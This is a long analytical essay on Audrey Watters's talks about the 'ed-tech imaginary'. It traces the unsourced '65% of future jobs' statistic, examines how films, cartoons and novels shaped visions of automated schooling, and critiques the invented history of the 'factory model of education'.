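# Audrey Watters on "The Ed-Tech Imaginary" and the Forgotten History of Education Technology

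## The two talks, the central idea, and the "65% of jobs" statistic

Education technology, or ed-tech, covers the devices, software and services that companies sell for teaching, testing and running schools. The term also refers to the industry itself. Audrey Watters has written about that industry since 2010, mostly as a critic. In June of that year Watters started Hack Education, a website that tracked new products and took no advertising. Watters stopped in June 2022 and returned to it in the autumn of 2024, by then working on a book about artificial intelligence and education. Watters's book *Teaching Machines* (2021) is a history of the devices that psychologists such as B. F. Skinner built, before computers, to automate and individualize lessons. Watters has also written a newsletter, *Second Breakfast*, since the summer of 2023.

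Watters argues in much of her work that people believe in education technology, plan around it and pay for it because of stories about the past and future of schools, and that many of these stories are false or impossible to check. She calls this collection of stories the "ed-tech imaginary".

### Berlin in 2019, online in 2020

Watters made the argument in two talks, which many accounts conflate. Watters gave the first, "Ed-Tech Agitprop", in November 2019 at OEB, a Berlin conference on learning technology formerly called Online Educa Berlin. Watters had twenty minutes, so the posted text contains more than the audience heard. Aaron Barlow, in *Teaching Without Teachers*, a blog post from the day of the talk, supposed that the listeners were mostly strangers and probably inclined to resist.

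The second, "The Ed-Tech Imaginary", was a keynote at the International Conference of the Learning Sciences (ICLS) in June 2020. The conference was planned for Nashville, but Watters spoke online because of the pandemic. She posted the text on Hack Education on 21 June.

The two talks are easy to confuse. Watters sent the title and abstract of the second talk to its organizers on 29 October 2019, a month before giving the first. The phrase "ed-tech imaginary" also appears in Training Journal's *TJ Interviews* (2019), where Watters, some weeks before Berlin, had not yet decided what to say there. The phrase fills the second Berlin slide, and the 2020 keynote repeats the Berlin definition almost word for word. The main difference is that in Berlin Watters criticized the statistics that speakers use to alarm an audience, and in 2020 criticized films, cartoons and novels.

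### What the two terms mean

In both talks, the imaginary is a collection of stories. Some explain why a technology is necessary or what it will do, and others tell "how we got here and where we are headed". The examples Watters gave Training Journal were a scene from *The Matrix* and the phrase "the factory model of education".

Watters's definition of the imaginary varies slightly between occasions, which matters for anyone who wants to test the idea. Watters described it to Training Journal as a habit of basing decisions and opinions about technology on fictions. In a class talk from autumn 2020, republished with Watters's permission as the National Education Policy Center's *Selling the Future of Ed-Tech (& Shaping Our Imaginations)*, Watters described it as the tendency of beliefs about ed-tech to follow fantasy as much as "science or pedagogy". Readers can confirm that the stories exist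 by collecting them, but it is much harder to show that the stories cause people to believe and decide as they do.

Scholars of science and technology use a similar-sounding term, "sociotechnical imaginaries", for the shared visions of a desirable future that a society attaches to its science. Watters does not mention that literature in the 2020 keynote, and the reference list on the Berlin slides does not include it.

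The stories become agitprop when people use them to win support. The word shortens the name of the Soviet Department for Agitation and Propaganda, whose job was to explain communist ideology and win people over to the party through posters, the press, radio and film. Watters sees the promotion of ed-tech as a similar process that prepares the public for a particular future. In a passage of the Berlin text that Read Write Respond's *Ed-Tech Agitprop* reproduces, Watters alleges a political agenda, an ideology, and a great deal of urgency, but rules out any "communist plot".

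The Berlin text also uses "agitprop" in a second, friendlier sense, for a tradition of radical art and theater in the 1920s. Its practitioners, including Bertolt Brecht, tried to make familiar things look strange so that audiences would stop taking them for granted, and Watters wanted to do this to ed-tech's own slogans. Donald Clark complained that her talk was the most ideological of the three in its session. Stephen Downes quotes the complaint in *Ed-Tech Agitprop*, a short commentary with the same title as the talk, and finds it a bit harsh. Watters' aim of turning agitprop against itself partly answers Clark, because it makes the talk's politics plain, but an openly political talk still needs to get its facts right.

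### From a story to a budget

Watters had sketched how the stories are supposed to work three years earlier, in *The Best Way to Predict the Future* (2016), a talk at Virginia Commonwealth University. The key passage is in MetaFilter's *Fantasy. Or as capitalism prefers to call it "market research"* (2016). More of the mechanism comes from the Berlin transcript, in the long extracts that a blogger copied and annotated in BoffoSocko's *Read Ed-Tech Agitprop by Audrey Watters*. Put together, the chain has four links:

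1. Someone tells a story about the future, often with a number in it and no source for the number.
2. Others repeat it to investors, university administrators, politicians and journalists until it passes for a fact. Watters' word for this is "factualized".
3. The supposed fact makes change look urgent, because institutions must adapt to the coming world or fail.
4. People with authority and money act on it, and this steers "dollars in a certain direction".

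Watters is more certain about some parts of this than others. In her 2020 keynote, she says the imaginary is "often the foundation of policies" but "certainly the foundation of keynotes and marketing pitches". That distinction seems right, because anyone can hear the stories in a keynote and trace their repetition through citations. Supporting the fourth link requires some reason to think that a ministry or an investor would have acted differently without the story.

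### Where the 65% came from

The first statistic on Watters's slides in *Ed-Tech Agitprop* (2019) is the claim that 65% of children now entering primary school will end up in jobs that don't exist yet. Her first reference is to Benjamin Doxtdator, a teacher in Brussels who had tried to find out who started the claim. In *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, Doxtdator (2017) found that the idea is much older than the 65% figure.

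On 28 October 1957, less than a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the insurance executive Devereux C. Josephs told a conference on the American high school that young people would "fill many jobs that do not now exist". He meant this as good news, since he expected the young to invent the new products themselves and many people to share the gains. He gave no figure. In 1973 Norman Kurland called such statements typical of the decade. Bill Clinton used the line in Birmingham during the 1996 election campaign. In August 2006 Richard Riley, who had been Clinton's education secretary, apparently added dates, saying that the ten jobs most in demand in 2010 had not existed in 2004. Ian Jukes, who was in the room, wrote this down as close to word for word as he could. Karl Fisch put it into a presentation for school staff, and Scott McLeod turned the presentation into *Shift Happens*,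 a video that went viral in 2007.

The 65% figure has a separate origin. Cathy Davidson, a professor at the City University of New York, popularized it in the book *Now You See It* (2011). In *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?*, Davidson (2017) recalled finding the figure in a 2007 book by the futurist Jim Carroll and following Carroll's citation to an Australian website. When readers kept quoting the number, Davidson tried to reach the people behind the study, but the site was gone and a new government had closed the Innovation Council of Australia, the body behind it. Davidson stopped using the figure in about 2012. In *How 'Jobs That Don't Exist Yet' Shape Educational 'Reinvention'*, Doxtdator (2018) reported that the footnote in Davidson's book cites a US Department of Labor study that does not contain the figure. The two accounts of the citation don't fully agree, but neither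 leads to a study that contains the figure.

*The Future of Jobs*, published by the World Economic Forum in January 2016, combined the old sentence with the newer number. The Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, introduced the 65% on the first page of the opening chapter as "one popular estimate". The endnote cites only the video *Shift Happens*, which makes a different claim, about the ten most wanted jobs of 2010, so the Forum's number came from a different line of descent than the source it cited.

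The lapse is odder because the rest of that document is based on real data. The Forum surveyed personnel chiefs at 371 companies, which together had more than 13 million employees, about how jobs would change up to 2020. A child who started school at six in 2016 would have been only ten by then, so the survey could not show what that child would do for a living. The sentence about children seems better supported than it is because it appears among tables of survey data.

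The claim also lost its dates between the video and the Forum. The video's version could be proved wrong because it gave dates, and its date had passed seven years before Doxtdator wrote. The Forum's version gives only a percentage. It concerns what today's schoolchildren will "ultimately" do, and some of them will still be working in the 2070s.

The lack of a traceable source does not prove the statistic false. Two British teacher-researchers, Daisy Christodoulou and Andrew Old, had also looked for its origin, and the BBC's statistics program *More or Less* broadcast the results in May 2017, as EdCan Network's *Building on Illusions* recounts. The program's researchers compared present job titles with past ones and estimated that, on the most generous count, perhaps a third of today's jobs are new. Davidson replied that a job title is not a job. A New York taxi driver who now drives for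 Uber has the same occupation but quite different working conditions, and in that sense close to 100% of jobs have changed. This is a fair point about work, but it means that the share of new jobs can be a third or nearly all, depending on what "new" means. The 65% figure therefore measures nothing until someone defines the term, and nobody who repeated it did.

### What the number did

The figure spread widely after 2016. In Canada, according to Doxtdator, a manager at the drug company Roche used it in a newspaper to argue for adaptable graduates, and a 2017 report for an Ontario skilled-trades group called it "widely accepted". Slashdot's *How Do Universities Prepare Graduates For Jobs That Don't Yet Exist?* quotes a news article that credits it to Universities UK, which represents British universities. In January, the World Economic Forum (2017) published a grimmer version, that as many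 as two-thirds of children entering primary school would leave education without the skills to get a job. This looks like the same number with a new meaning. The original claim still appeared on the Forum's site in 2026, under the video *This tech expert argues that we're teaching our kids useless knowledge*.

The most senior official to use the statistic was Betsy DeVos, then US education secretary, who told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that 65 percent of the jobs that children starting kindergarten would eventually hold did not yet exist. When a reporter asked the Department of Education for a source, a spokesperson answered that the figure "might be an underestimation" and pointed to a report by the computer maker Dell, according to Chalkbeat's *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017). The Dell report was the origin of a headline that put the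 share at 85 percent of the jobs of 2030, a figure based on a workshop of unnamed experts.

The evidence for the first two links of Watters' chain is very strong. The Forum's flagship report on the labor market included a number that nobody can trace to a study, and DeVos, a cabinet secretary, repeated it, whether she got it from the report or from elsewhere. The third link is also well supported. The Forum used the 65% figure a second time, under the heading "Rethinking education systems", to introduce a complaint about outdated school practices and a call for business to help imagine a new curriculum. DeVos said immediately after citing the figure that people had to think differently about what education is for.

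The fourth link is less clear. Chalkbeat's article says the statistic bolstered a view that DeVos held, but it also suggests that such claims "seem to be a driving force" behind some policymakers' approach, which is a different relation. The department's reply fits the first better. Officials who had relied on the number would have had reason to worry when it turned out to have no source, but these officials responded with a bigger number. None of Doxtdator's articles, Chalkbeat's article or Watters' 2020 keynote identifies a law, budget or purchase that was decided by the 65% figure.

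The statistic probably doesn't decide the policy. Davidson gave it up but kept the conclusion that schools and universities date from the industrial revolution and need rethinking, which is itself one of the stories Watters disputes. Doxtdator, citing Okhee Lee and Michael Salwen, presents Josephs as defending American schools while critics attacked them over Sputnik, so the same sentence could accompany a defense of the schools in 1957 and an indictment of them in 2016.

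Doxtdator argues that existing interests produce these stories. Talk of unready children blames schools and individuals for bad jobs, and draws attention away from wages, taxes and unions. Doxtdator cites a 2015 exchange in which the journalist Gillian Tett said she had asked chief executives at Davos what to do about inequality, and they had answered "education, education, and a bit of digital inclusion". On this reading, the statistic survives because it is useful to people who already know what they want, so debunking it may change very little. Watters could accept most of this, since agitprop also starts from an agenda.

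### The other four claims

The Berlin slides list four more claims of the same type, some weaker than others: that the "half-life" of skills is five years, that people change jobs more often than ever and do a wider variety of new ones, that automation will take 40% of all jobs within 15 years, and that technology is changing faster than ever.

The claim that skills have a half-life of five years is the flimsiest. It would mean that a worker with no retraining had half of the original skills left after five years and a quarter after ten. That may describe someone who maintains a particular piece of software, but it is a strange description of a nurse, a waiter or a janitor. Arguing against DeVos, Chalkbeat pointed out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected these occupations to be among those adding the most jobs between 2016 and 2026.

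Watters answered claims about job changing with research on the American labor market. The reference slide lists two studies from regional Federal Reserve banks, one on moves from job to job and one on the mix of occupations since 1860, and work from the Economic Policy Institute on older workers in nonstandard jobs. The fourth item is *Dynamism in Retreat*, from the Economic Innovation Group. Its title indicates her argument that turnover in the American economy has been declining and that the frequent job changer on the conference slide is not the typical worker.

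The automation forecast extends to 2034, fifteen years after the Berlin talk, and not quite half of that time has passed. Watters objected in 2019 that the figure came without a source and served to frighten people, and the Berlin text compares "robots are coming for your jobs" to the same warning about immigrants. Even if both objections are right, the forecast could still prove roughly true. AI is far more capable than it was when Watters spoke, and its effect on employment remains in dispute. Chalkbeat's *Why AI feels so different for schools than prior technologies* describes an experiment in which more educated people did much better than less educated people on a workplace-like exercise without AI, but their lead shrank substantially with it. The article describes the prediction that follows, a "deskilling" in which AI replaces many well-paid office workers, but says this is hardly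 inevitable, since AI might create jobs as well as remove them, or mostly assist workers.

Watters had done the most work on the claim about the speed of technology, which also drew the sharpest reply. In *Memory Machines and Collective Memory*, an essay published in EDUCAUSE Review in 2017, two years before the Berlin talk, Watters examined a popular chart of how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of Americans. The bars get shorter toward the present, partly because of the start dates the chart uses. It dates the mobile phone from 1983 and the internet from 1991, although a Motorola executive made the first mobile call in 1973 and the first link of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, dates from 1969. These late dates make recent inventions look quick to spread. The chart also starts electricity in 1873, years before most people could have had it at home, and early dates like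 this make older inventions look slow. Watters noted that economic historians usually count from the first commercial sale until half the population has the invention.

Watters also relies on the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that electricity, sanitation, the combustion engine and the other great inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life more than computers have. WUWM's *Episode 772 Small Change*, a radio program with Gordon, makes the stronger claim that the world is changing more slowly than it was a hundred years ago.

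Downes disagreed: "The historians are wrong about that." Downes accepted that Watters' overall point might be right, but wanted it made more precisely and with better evidence, and also seems to have searched the web without success for one of the talk's anecdotes, about a 3D-printed cat. The request for precision is a good one, because how quickly households buy a device, how often inventors produce something new and how much an invention raises living standards are separate quantities that need not change together. Gordon's case is mainly about living standards, while the chart is about how quickly households buy devices. Both arguments also predate today's chatbots, which any count of how fast people adopt new technology would now have to include.

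## Films, novels and cartoons as pictures of the future school

The stories in Watters's 2020 keynote have a much larger audience than the statistics she attacked in Berlin, which circulate mostly among people who go to conferences and write reports. In the text on Hack Education, she grants that TED Talks are popular but points out that millions more people have watched Keanu Reeves in *The Matrix*. She thinks the film has been more central to ideas about the future of learning than any book or article on the subject.

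### Knowledge as something to load

In *The Matrix* (1999), a crewmate loads training programs into Neo's brain through a cable, and Neo then says he knows kung fu. Watters sees the scene as a picture of learning in which only speed and efficiency matter. She finds its appeal puzzling, since the film is a dystopia, and suggests that the reason may be less that people want to learn this way than that they have no other ideal.

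Her real-life parallel is Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab. In TED's *26 ideas from the future* (2014), he answered a question about what might change the world in the next thirty years. He thought that reading might be an inefficient way to take in information, and predicted that people would swallow a pill and know English or Shakespeare. The information would travel through the bloodstream to the brain and settle in the right places. "This isn't far-fetched," he told TED. He didn't explain in his answer how a pill could store a language or how the brain would read it.

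Watters is more interested in what "know" would mean if the pill worked than in whether it could work. People who know Shakespeare have usually read the plays, seen some of them and argued about them, and the pill skips all of that. She calls the result a "hollowed-out epistemology", a view of knowledge that leaves out human experience, culture and bodies. A startup founder once asked her what would happen if AI could teach people Chinese in a weekend. Watters laughed at him, but later thought she should have asked why Americans treat students who speak another language at home as deficient instead of talented.

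Watters says the film "creeps into" promises like these, but Negroponte's answer doesn't mention it, and her own research suggests an older source. *Selling the Future of Ed-Tech (& Shaping Our Imaginations)*, the class talk from autumn 2020 on Hack Education, describes a postcard made for the 1900 World's Fair in Paris that shows a school in the year 2000. Boys in headsets sit at rows of desks while the teacher feeds textbooks into a machine and another boy turns the crank. Wires carry the contents to the pupils' heads. The idea of learning by wire was about a century old when *The Matrix* came out, so the film probably made it more vivid and familiar rather than supplying it.

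The same talk includes Thomas Edison's 1913 prediction that films would soon replace textbooks. Edison was selling such films, which makes his prediction a better example of what Watters calls agitprop than the postcard or *The Matrix*, whose makers had nothing to sell to schools.

### The push-button school

In May 1958, American newspapers printed "Push-Button Education", a cartoon in Arthur Radebaugh's Sunday strip *Closer Than We Think*. Gizmodo's *The Push-Button School of Tomorrow (1958)* dates it to 5 May, but Gizmodo's *Closer Than We Think! (1958-1963)* gives 25 May, which is more likely because it was a Sunday. At its peak the strip reached about 19 million readers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Arthur Radebaugh’s Shiny Happy Future*. In the cartoon, a teacher appears on a large screen, and each desk has its own console with buttons and a small camera. One boy ignores the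 lesson and waves to someone in a gyrocopter outside. According to the caption, machines would be "geared" to each student so that pupils could advance as fast as their abilities allowed.

Watters equates this with personalized learning, the current term for instruction that software adjusts to each pupil. The article that Radebaugh drew on resembles personalized learning even more closely. Simon Ramo, an engineer who helped develop the intercontinental ballistic missile, published it in October 1957 in *Engineering and Science*, a magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Students in Ramo's high school carry a stamped plate that identifies them to every machine. In trigonometry, they watch a film in a group and answer questions by pressing buttons. Later, each student sits alone at another machine, which uses the earlier score to choose what to show. It repeats what the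 student missed and skips quickly over what the student has shown they know. The machines can automatically drop a student who falls too far behind, though a skilled teacher would see that student first.

Ramo's own account was much more guarded than the cartoon. He told readers that he was "neither predicting nor recommending" this school and was describing it only to make some points later, mainly about money. A trigonometry course might need a hundred hours of film. Tens of millions of viewers share the cost of a cinema film, but the course would have a small audience, and Ramo put its cost at thousands of dollars per student. Teachers did both the routine and the difficult work for less than machines would cost for the routine work alone. To Ramo this showed that the nation spent too little on education, and he compared it to a pharaoh who won't buy bulldozers because slaves are cheaper.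 Seven months later the cartoon's caption said that Ramo had "already proposed" plans for a push-button school, omitting his qualifications much as the 65% statistic came to be repeated without its dates.

The keynote also simplifies Ramo's essay. Watters says that "learning engineers" replace teachers in it. Ramo's term was "teaching engineer", and he used it for the people who would design the machines and the lessons. His future school would keep a staff of highly skilled teachers, and conventional teaching would remain a substantial part of its work. He did expect fewer teachers to educate more pupils, so Watters is partly right, but she exaggerates how far he meant to replace them.

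Still, Ramo's disclaimer may have been partly modesty. Watters reported in an earlier essay on Hack Education (2015) that Ramo received a patent at age 100 for a computer-based learning system that adapts to its user. The system would "preferably, but not necessarily" include an instructor. She also quotes James D. Finn, a professor of instructional technology at the University of Southern California, who ranked Ramo's essay among the greatest visions of what education might become. Finn's praise is better evidence of influence than the cartoon's readership, because it shows someone in the field took the idea seriously.

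Watters contrasts the cartoon with an article by B. F. Skinner from the same year and asks her audience to guess which one more Americans read. The article, "Teaching Machines" (Skinner, 1958), appeared in *Science* on 24 October, months after the cartoon. It opens with the same problem, that more people want an education than new schools and newly trained teachers can serve, and Skinner concludes that education needs labor-saving equipment. Skinner and the cartoonist were both responding to crowded classrooms, so they could have told similar stories without one influencing the other.

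*The Jetsons*, an animated comedy about a family of the future, gives Watters her best example of how little these visions change. Elroy Jetson's robot teacher, Mrs. Brainmocker, appeared only in the last episode of the original run, in 1963. She rolls around the room and hands out report cards, but the children still sit in rows while she stands at the front and punishes a boy for watching *The Flintstones* on his watch instead of paying attention. Watters notices that the robot looks like the AutoTutor, a teaching machine that U.S. Industries had released in 1960, with buttons on the front and a printed score that came out of the top. If the likeness is not a coincidence, the machine influenced the cartoon.

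The children's book that Watters took to the 2020 class is similarly inconsistent. *The Kids' Whole Future Catalog*, published in 1982, promised schools with no desks, pencils or teachers. It also featured Leachim, a robot that Michael Freeman built to help his wife teach fourth grade. Leachim knew the names of the pupils' pets and could work with five children at once. Freeman also sold a toy version, which played multiple-choice questions from a tape. "Some people simply cannot imagine a world without multiple choice tests," Watters writes of the combination on Hack Education. Like Ramo's article, the book mixed invention with machines that existed or nearly did. It presented flight simulators as the future of learning, though the first one dates from 1929.

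Watters also lists technology founders who were children around that time, including Elon Musk, Larry Page and Sal Khan, and wonders whether any of them owned the book. She presents this only as a guess.

### Who is missing from these futures

Watters asked the class who makes such predictions, whom they benefit and whom they ignore. One page of the catalog shows pupils touring the world in a school airship, and she wondered whether the ground beneath it was covered in rubble. In her keynote, posted on Hack Education, she answers more directly, saying of the postwar examples, "This ed-tech imaginary is segregated." There are no Black students in the push-button school and no Black people in *The Jetsons*. She replies by quoting the artist Alisha Wormsley, "there are Black people in the future", and says that decolonizing the curriculum also means decolonizing the ed-tech imaginary.

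Readers can check this part of the argument by looking at the pictures, and the dates strengthen it. In September 1957, soldiers escorted nine Black students into Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, past crowds who wanted to keep them out. Ramo's article about the "coming crisis in education" appeared the following month, and the crisis it describes is a shortage of scientists, engineers and teachers. His high school of the future leaves out the most violent conflict in American schools at that time. A plan that treats education as a problem of staffing and equipment can easily ignore which children are allowed into the school.

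The criticism doesn't fit all of Watters's examples equally well. In *The Matrix*, a Black actor, Laurence Fishburne, plays Morpheus, who trains the hero. It is also harder to connect the drawings of 1958 to the software of 2020. Watters does so with Ruha Benjamin's phrase "the new Jim Code", for technology that reproduces racial discrimination, and by asking how much of ed-tech comes from people who imagine students as cheats or criminals. The keynote leaves that question open, and an all-white cartoon isn't enough to answer it without evidence about particular products.

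### Do builders follow the fiction?

If these stories affect what companies make, some employees should say so. Watters offers two cases. One is that Mark Zuckerberg gave everyone at Facebook a copy of *Ready Player One*, Ernest Cline's 2011 novel about people who spend their lives in a virtual world. Press reports at the time described something narrower. Cline told Fortune (2015) that people at Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality company, described the book as "like required reading for new employees". A year later, Business Insider quoted him saying that people there cited it as a big influence.

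The narrower version is still good evidence of influence. Business Insider quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, as saying that many people at the company had read science fiction, so the goal was clear even though their product was not yet the one they wanted. But Luckey was talking about headsets, so his statement is not direct evidence about schools.

The other case is Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. Watters quotes his remark that the science fiction he likes tends to relate to the academy's work, "like Orson Scott Card's 'Ender's Game' series", in which the military trains gifted children with war games. She asks sarcastically whether online math lectures are like a novel that justifies imperialism and genocide. A post by Watters (2015) shows that Khan's sentence also named Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, which the keynote leaves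 out.

The missing half would have helped her argument. In the remark, Khan says only that the books resemble his work. In *Five Book Recommendations from Sal*, however, he says that Khan Academy was "inspired in part by the Foundation series", whose idea of collecting and spreading knowledge for the benefit of humanity appealed to him. He adds that Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* helped persuade him that the world needed something like the academy. Founders can make their memories neater than the events were, particularly when writing to supporters, but this is a direct claim of influence from someone Watters names. The books he credits, though, are about spreading knowledge rather than training child soldiers.

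The best evidence involves a novel that Watters put on a reading list in 2015 but didn't mention in the keynote. In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, published in the mid-1990s, a poor girl called Nell receives the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that adapts to her as she grows and eventually makes her powerful. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, says that most technologists interested in learning would describe their dream as "building the Primer". In *Exorcising us of the Primer*, Matuschak (2024) says he once shared the dream and that the whole field is "haunted" by it. This is one person's impression, but he works in the field and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of an idea he wants to escape.

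Matuschak's objections are close to Watters's. The Primer has goals for Nell that it never tells her. The man who commissions it wants independent thinkers, yet Nell spends years solving problems the book sets and never starts a substantial project of her own. The book also keeps her in a fantasy world, away from other people and from any purpose beyond learning. Matuschak thinks this plot device became ed-tech's shared goal because people in the field never described a better one, and he doesn't blame the novelist for that. If he is right, fiction has the most influence where a profession lacks clear aims of its own, which would help explain why one novel can matter so much in ed-tech.

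In June 2025 Stephenson reminded an audience of AI researchers in San Francisco that three girls in the novel receive copies of the Primer, and that two of them lose interest and put it aside. In *Emerson, AI, and The Force* (Stephenson, 2025), he is pleased to have made the results so uneven. The technologists whom Matuschak describes seem to remember mainly the third girl. Stephenson also says that he was influenced by the techno-utopian thinking of the mid-1990s, when many people, himself included, assumed that giving everyone access to the world's knowledge would release enormous human potential. So the novel that later gave technologists their goal had taken its optimism partly from the technology world.

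By 2026 the idea had reached investors. Product Hunt's *Y Combinator* lists "The Primer" among the topics that Y Combinator, a leading funder of startups, wanted to support that autumn. This is close to the last step Watters describes, in which a story influences where money goes. It doesn't quite prove that influence, because investors were already interested in AI tutors and might have funded the same products under another name.

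### *A Clockwork Orange* and the teaching machine

Watters's boldest suggestion is that Stanley Kubrick's *A Clockwork Orange* helped turn the public against teaching machines. The film, which opened in December 1971, is based on Anthony Burgess's 1962 novel (Watters gives 1963). In the film, the state tries to cure a violent young man by giving him drugs that make him sick while forcing him to watch violent films. Watters contends that it damaged Skinner's reputation more than any hostile review did. She then asks whether people rejected teaching machines, for "a short time, at least", partly because the imaginary had shifted and they recognized something inhuman in "behavioral engineering".

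The treatment in the film makes people associate unwanted behavior with pain or nausea, whereas Skinner believed in rewarding wanted behavior, which he thought worked much better. Watters says so herself, and it doesn't hurt her argument, because a film can ruin a scientist's reputation by showing something the scientist never did. But she lacks evidence that this film ruined Skinner's. She cites an essay in which Burgess called the enforced conditioning of a mind evil, but the essay was unpublished and so can't have changed public opinion. She also cites a Senate subcommittee that investigated behavior modification in 1974, which shows political concern after the film but not that the film caused it.

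Readers could also have turned against Skinner because of what he wrote. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, published in 1971, the same year as the film, he told a large public that freedom was an illusion, and Noam Chomsky and Ayn Rand both attacked the book. Watters gives a more plausible account of Skinner's reputation in a later interview, The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?* She treats the film as one cause among several, alongside Chomsky's criticism and a general suspicion of governments and corporations with the power to control people.

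Even so, the dates don't fit the suggestion that Kubrick's film made sales of the machines fall. The film opened in December 1971, and Watters herself places the height of the teaching-machine craze at the time of *The Jetsons*, whose original run had ended more than eight years earlier. Neither the keynote nor the interview gives sales figures, so it's unclear exactly when sales fell, but a craze that peaked in the early 1960s had probably faded before the film opened. A more ordinary cause appears in the interview, where Watters says the first students to use the machines were delighted at first but bored after three weeks. The film could still have made it harder to revive the machines in the 1970s.

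### The carrier bag

Watters wants to keep stories about education, and she ends the keynote with some that she prefers. She reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a novel about bad schooling as well as bad science. Victor Frankenstein reads the alchemists without a guide, and his father's dismissal of them makes him more curious. The creature he abandons learns to speak by secretly watching a family. Both acquire knowledge without anyone to care for them or help them use it.

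Her main alternative comes from the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. In "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction", Le Guin recalls the scene in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* where an ape kills with a bone and then throws it into the air, where it becomes a spaceship. "I'm not telling that story," she writes. She is more interested in the bag, another early tool, which people used to carry grain or a child, or to keep things they wanted to look at again. She thinks a novel should be like a bag, with room for many people and things, and that heroes look rather silly inside one.

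Watters proposes a "carrier bag theory of ed-tech" along the same lines. She thinks the usual stories have a hero, a machine and a disruption, whereas education should be "a practice of care, not conquest", with knowledge that sustains a community. She doesn't say what, if anything, a school that took this seriously would buy. Matuschak, who starts from a different novel, is a little more specific. He wants tools that help people with projects they already care about, alongside other people and out in the world, though he admits he still has only a hazy idea of what those tools would look like.

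## The invented history of schools and the forgotten failures of ed-tech

Stories about the future of schools usually come with a story about their past, because a new product looks more necessary if schools have stood still for a century. Watters complains that people in ed-tech tell a false history of schools and forget the real history of their own products. She sometimes treats these as the same problem, as when she gives the "factory model of education" as an example of amnesia in Hack Education's *What Happens When Ed-Tech Forgets?*, a talk to a New York University class in late 2020. But the two complaints need different evidence. A historian can check a false story against the record. To show forgetting, Watters needs examples of people who had reason to know about a failure and either didn't know or acted as if they didn't.

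### Khan's history of schooling

The phrase "factory model of education" refers to the claim that reformers designed modern schools like factories, or to supply factories with workers, and that schools have hardly changed since. Arne Duncan, then US education secretary, said in 2010 that American schools largely kept to a "century-old, industrial-age factory model of education". His examples were requiring students to spend a set time in class before graduating and paying teachers by credentials and seniority.

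In *The Invented History of 'The Factory Model of Education'*, Watters (2015) starts with Duncan's remark and collects similar ones. Anant Agarwal, head of the online course provider edX, called it "pathetic" that education hadn't changed in hundreds of years. The columnist David Brooks wrote in 2012 that America had copied an 18th-century Prussian model "designed to create docile subjects and factory workers".

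Sal Khan gives a much fuller version in a video history of about eleven minutes, recorded in 2012 with Michael Noer, a writer for *Forbes*. Hack Education (2015) includes a partial transcript, which Watters typed out because she feared the video would vanish from the internet. Khan starts around 1800 with the Prussians, who grouped pupils by age and moved them along at one pace. He compares the year groups to buckets on an assembly line. In his account, Horace Mann, the Massachusetts school reformer, brings the model to America in about 1840. In 1892 the Committee of Ten, led by the president of Harvard, settles on twelve years of schooling and decides when pupils should study geometry and physics. Noer says that "we basically get stuck there for 120 years", and Khan agrees: "It is static to the present day." The video then jumps to the internet and Khan Academy.

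Khan is kinder to the old reformers than Brooks is. He calls the Prussian idea of free schooling for all egalitarian, and he credits the Committee of Ten with wanting all pupils to learn algebra, instead of deciding after eighth grade that some would only need to work in a factory. That doesn't fit the theory that schools existed to produce factory hands. Khan keeps only the factory story's fixed pace and its claim that nothing has changed.

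The claim that nothing has changed is the easiest part to refute, and Watters did so within weeks of the video, in Hack Education's *Sal Khan's History of Education* (2012). The 120 years the video leaves out include the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education and the 1975 law on the education of disabled children. In those years, John Dewey, Maria Montessori and other educators objected to regimented schools and built alternatives. Researchers also spent decades studying software that responds to each learner, an idea that Watters says the video credits to Khan.

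The earlier part of the timeline has problems too. Prussia had little industry when Frederick the Great formalized its schools in the late 1700s, so training factory workers can hardly have been the purpose. Before Mann, some American colonies had laws requiring parents to educate their children, and charity schools offered free places. American schools, unlike Prussia's, stayed largely under state and local control. The historian Sherman Dorn, whom Watters quotes, adds that there was no single "industrial era" for schools to copy. In the early nineteenth century, Americans were trying out one-room schools, academies, the first high schools and huge city schools at the same time. Tuition-free public systems mostly came later, in the age of railroads and monopolies.

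### When schools became "factories"

Two days after the essay, Watters answered her critics in *Men Explain "The Factory Model of Education" to Me*, using evidence from Google Books. She found no use of "factory model of education" in the 1840s, when Khan says the model arrived in America, and no use of "Prussian model" in books from 1800 to 2008. The factory phrase spread only after 1970, the year the futurist Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock*. Toffler called mass education an "ingenious machine constructed by industrialism to produce the kind of adults it needed". In his account, students were the raw material and teachers the workers, and bells and assigned seats prepared children for the factory. Watters says Toffler popularized this version of events, but she doesn't say he coined the phrase.

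The search shows only when the phrase came into use, however, and an idea can be much older than its usual name. Herbst (2004), in *An International Brotherhood of Whigs*, says historians have long considered it a commonplace that Prussia's example played a crucial role in American public schooling. American reformers eagerly discussed an 1834 report on Prussian schools by the Frenchman Victor Cousin. Khan is therefore right that they borrowed from Prussia.

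The factory comparison is also old. Caulfield (2014), in *The Original Factory Education Was a Personalized Learning Experiment*, quotes a clergyman who in 1820 admired the Madras system of schooling because it resembled "the various machinery of a cloth manufactory". The Madras system was a form of monitorial school, where older pupils taught younger ones. Cuban, in *Whatever Happened to Monitorial Schools?*, describes the best-known version, which Joseph Lancaster started in London in the 1790s for the poor children of factory workers and others, with one paid teacher supervising a huge room. Watters names monitorial schools as a rival to the Prussian model, so one of the earliest kinds of school to be compared to a factory was not the Prussian kind in Khan's story.

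By the early twentieth century, both critics and supporters were comparing schools to factories. Margaret Haley, a Chicago teacher, complained that administrators were "factory-izing education" and turning the teacher into "a mere factory hand". Ellwood Cubberley, a Stanford professor who wrote widely read guides for school administrators, wrote approvingly that "our schools are, in a sense, factories" and called children the raw products. Cuban (2014) points out in *Schools as Factories* that people admired the idea at the time, and that Dewey was among the few who objected.

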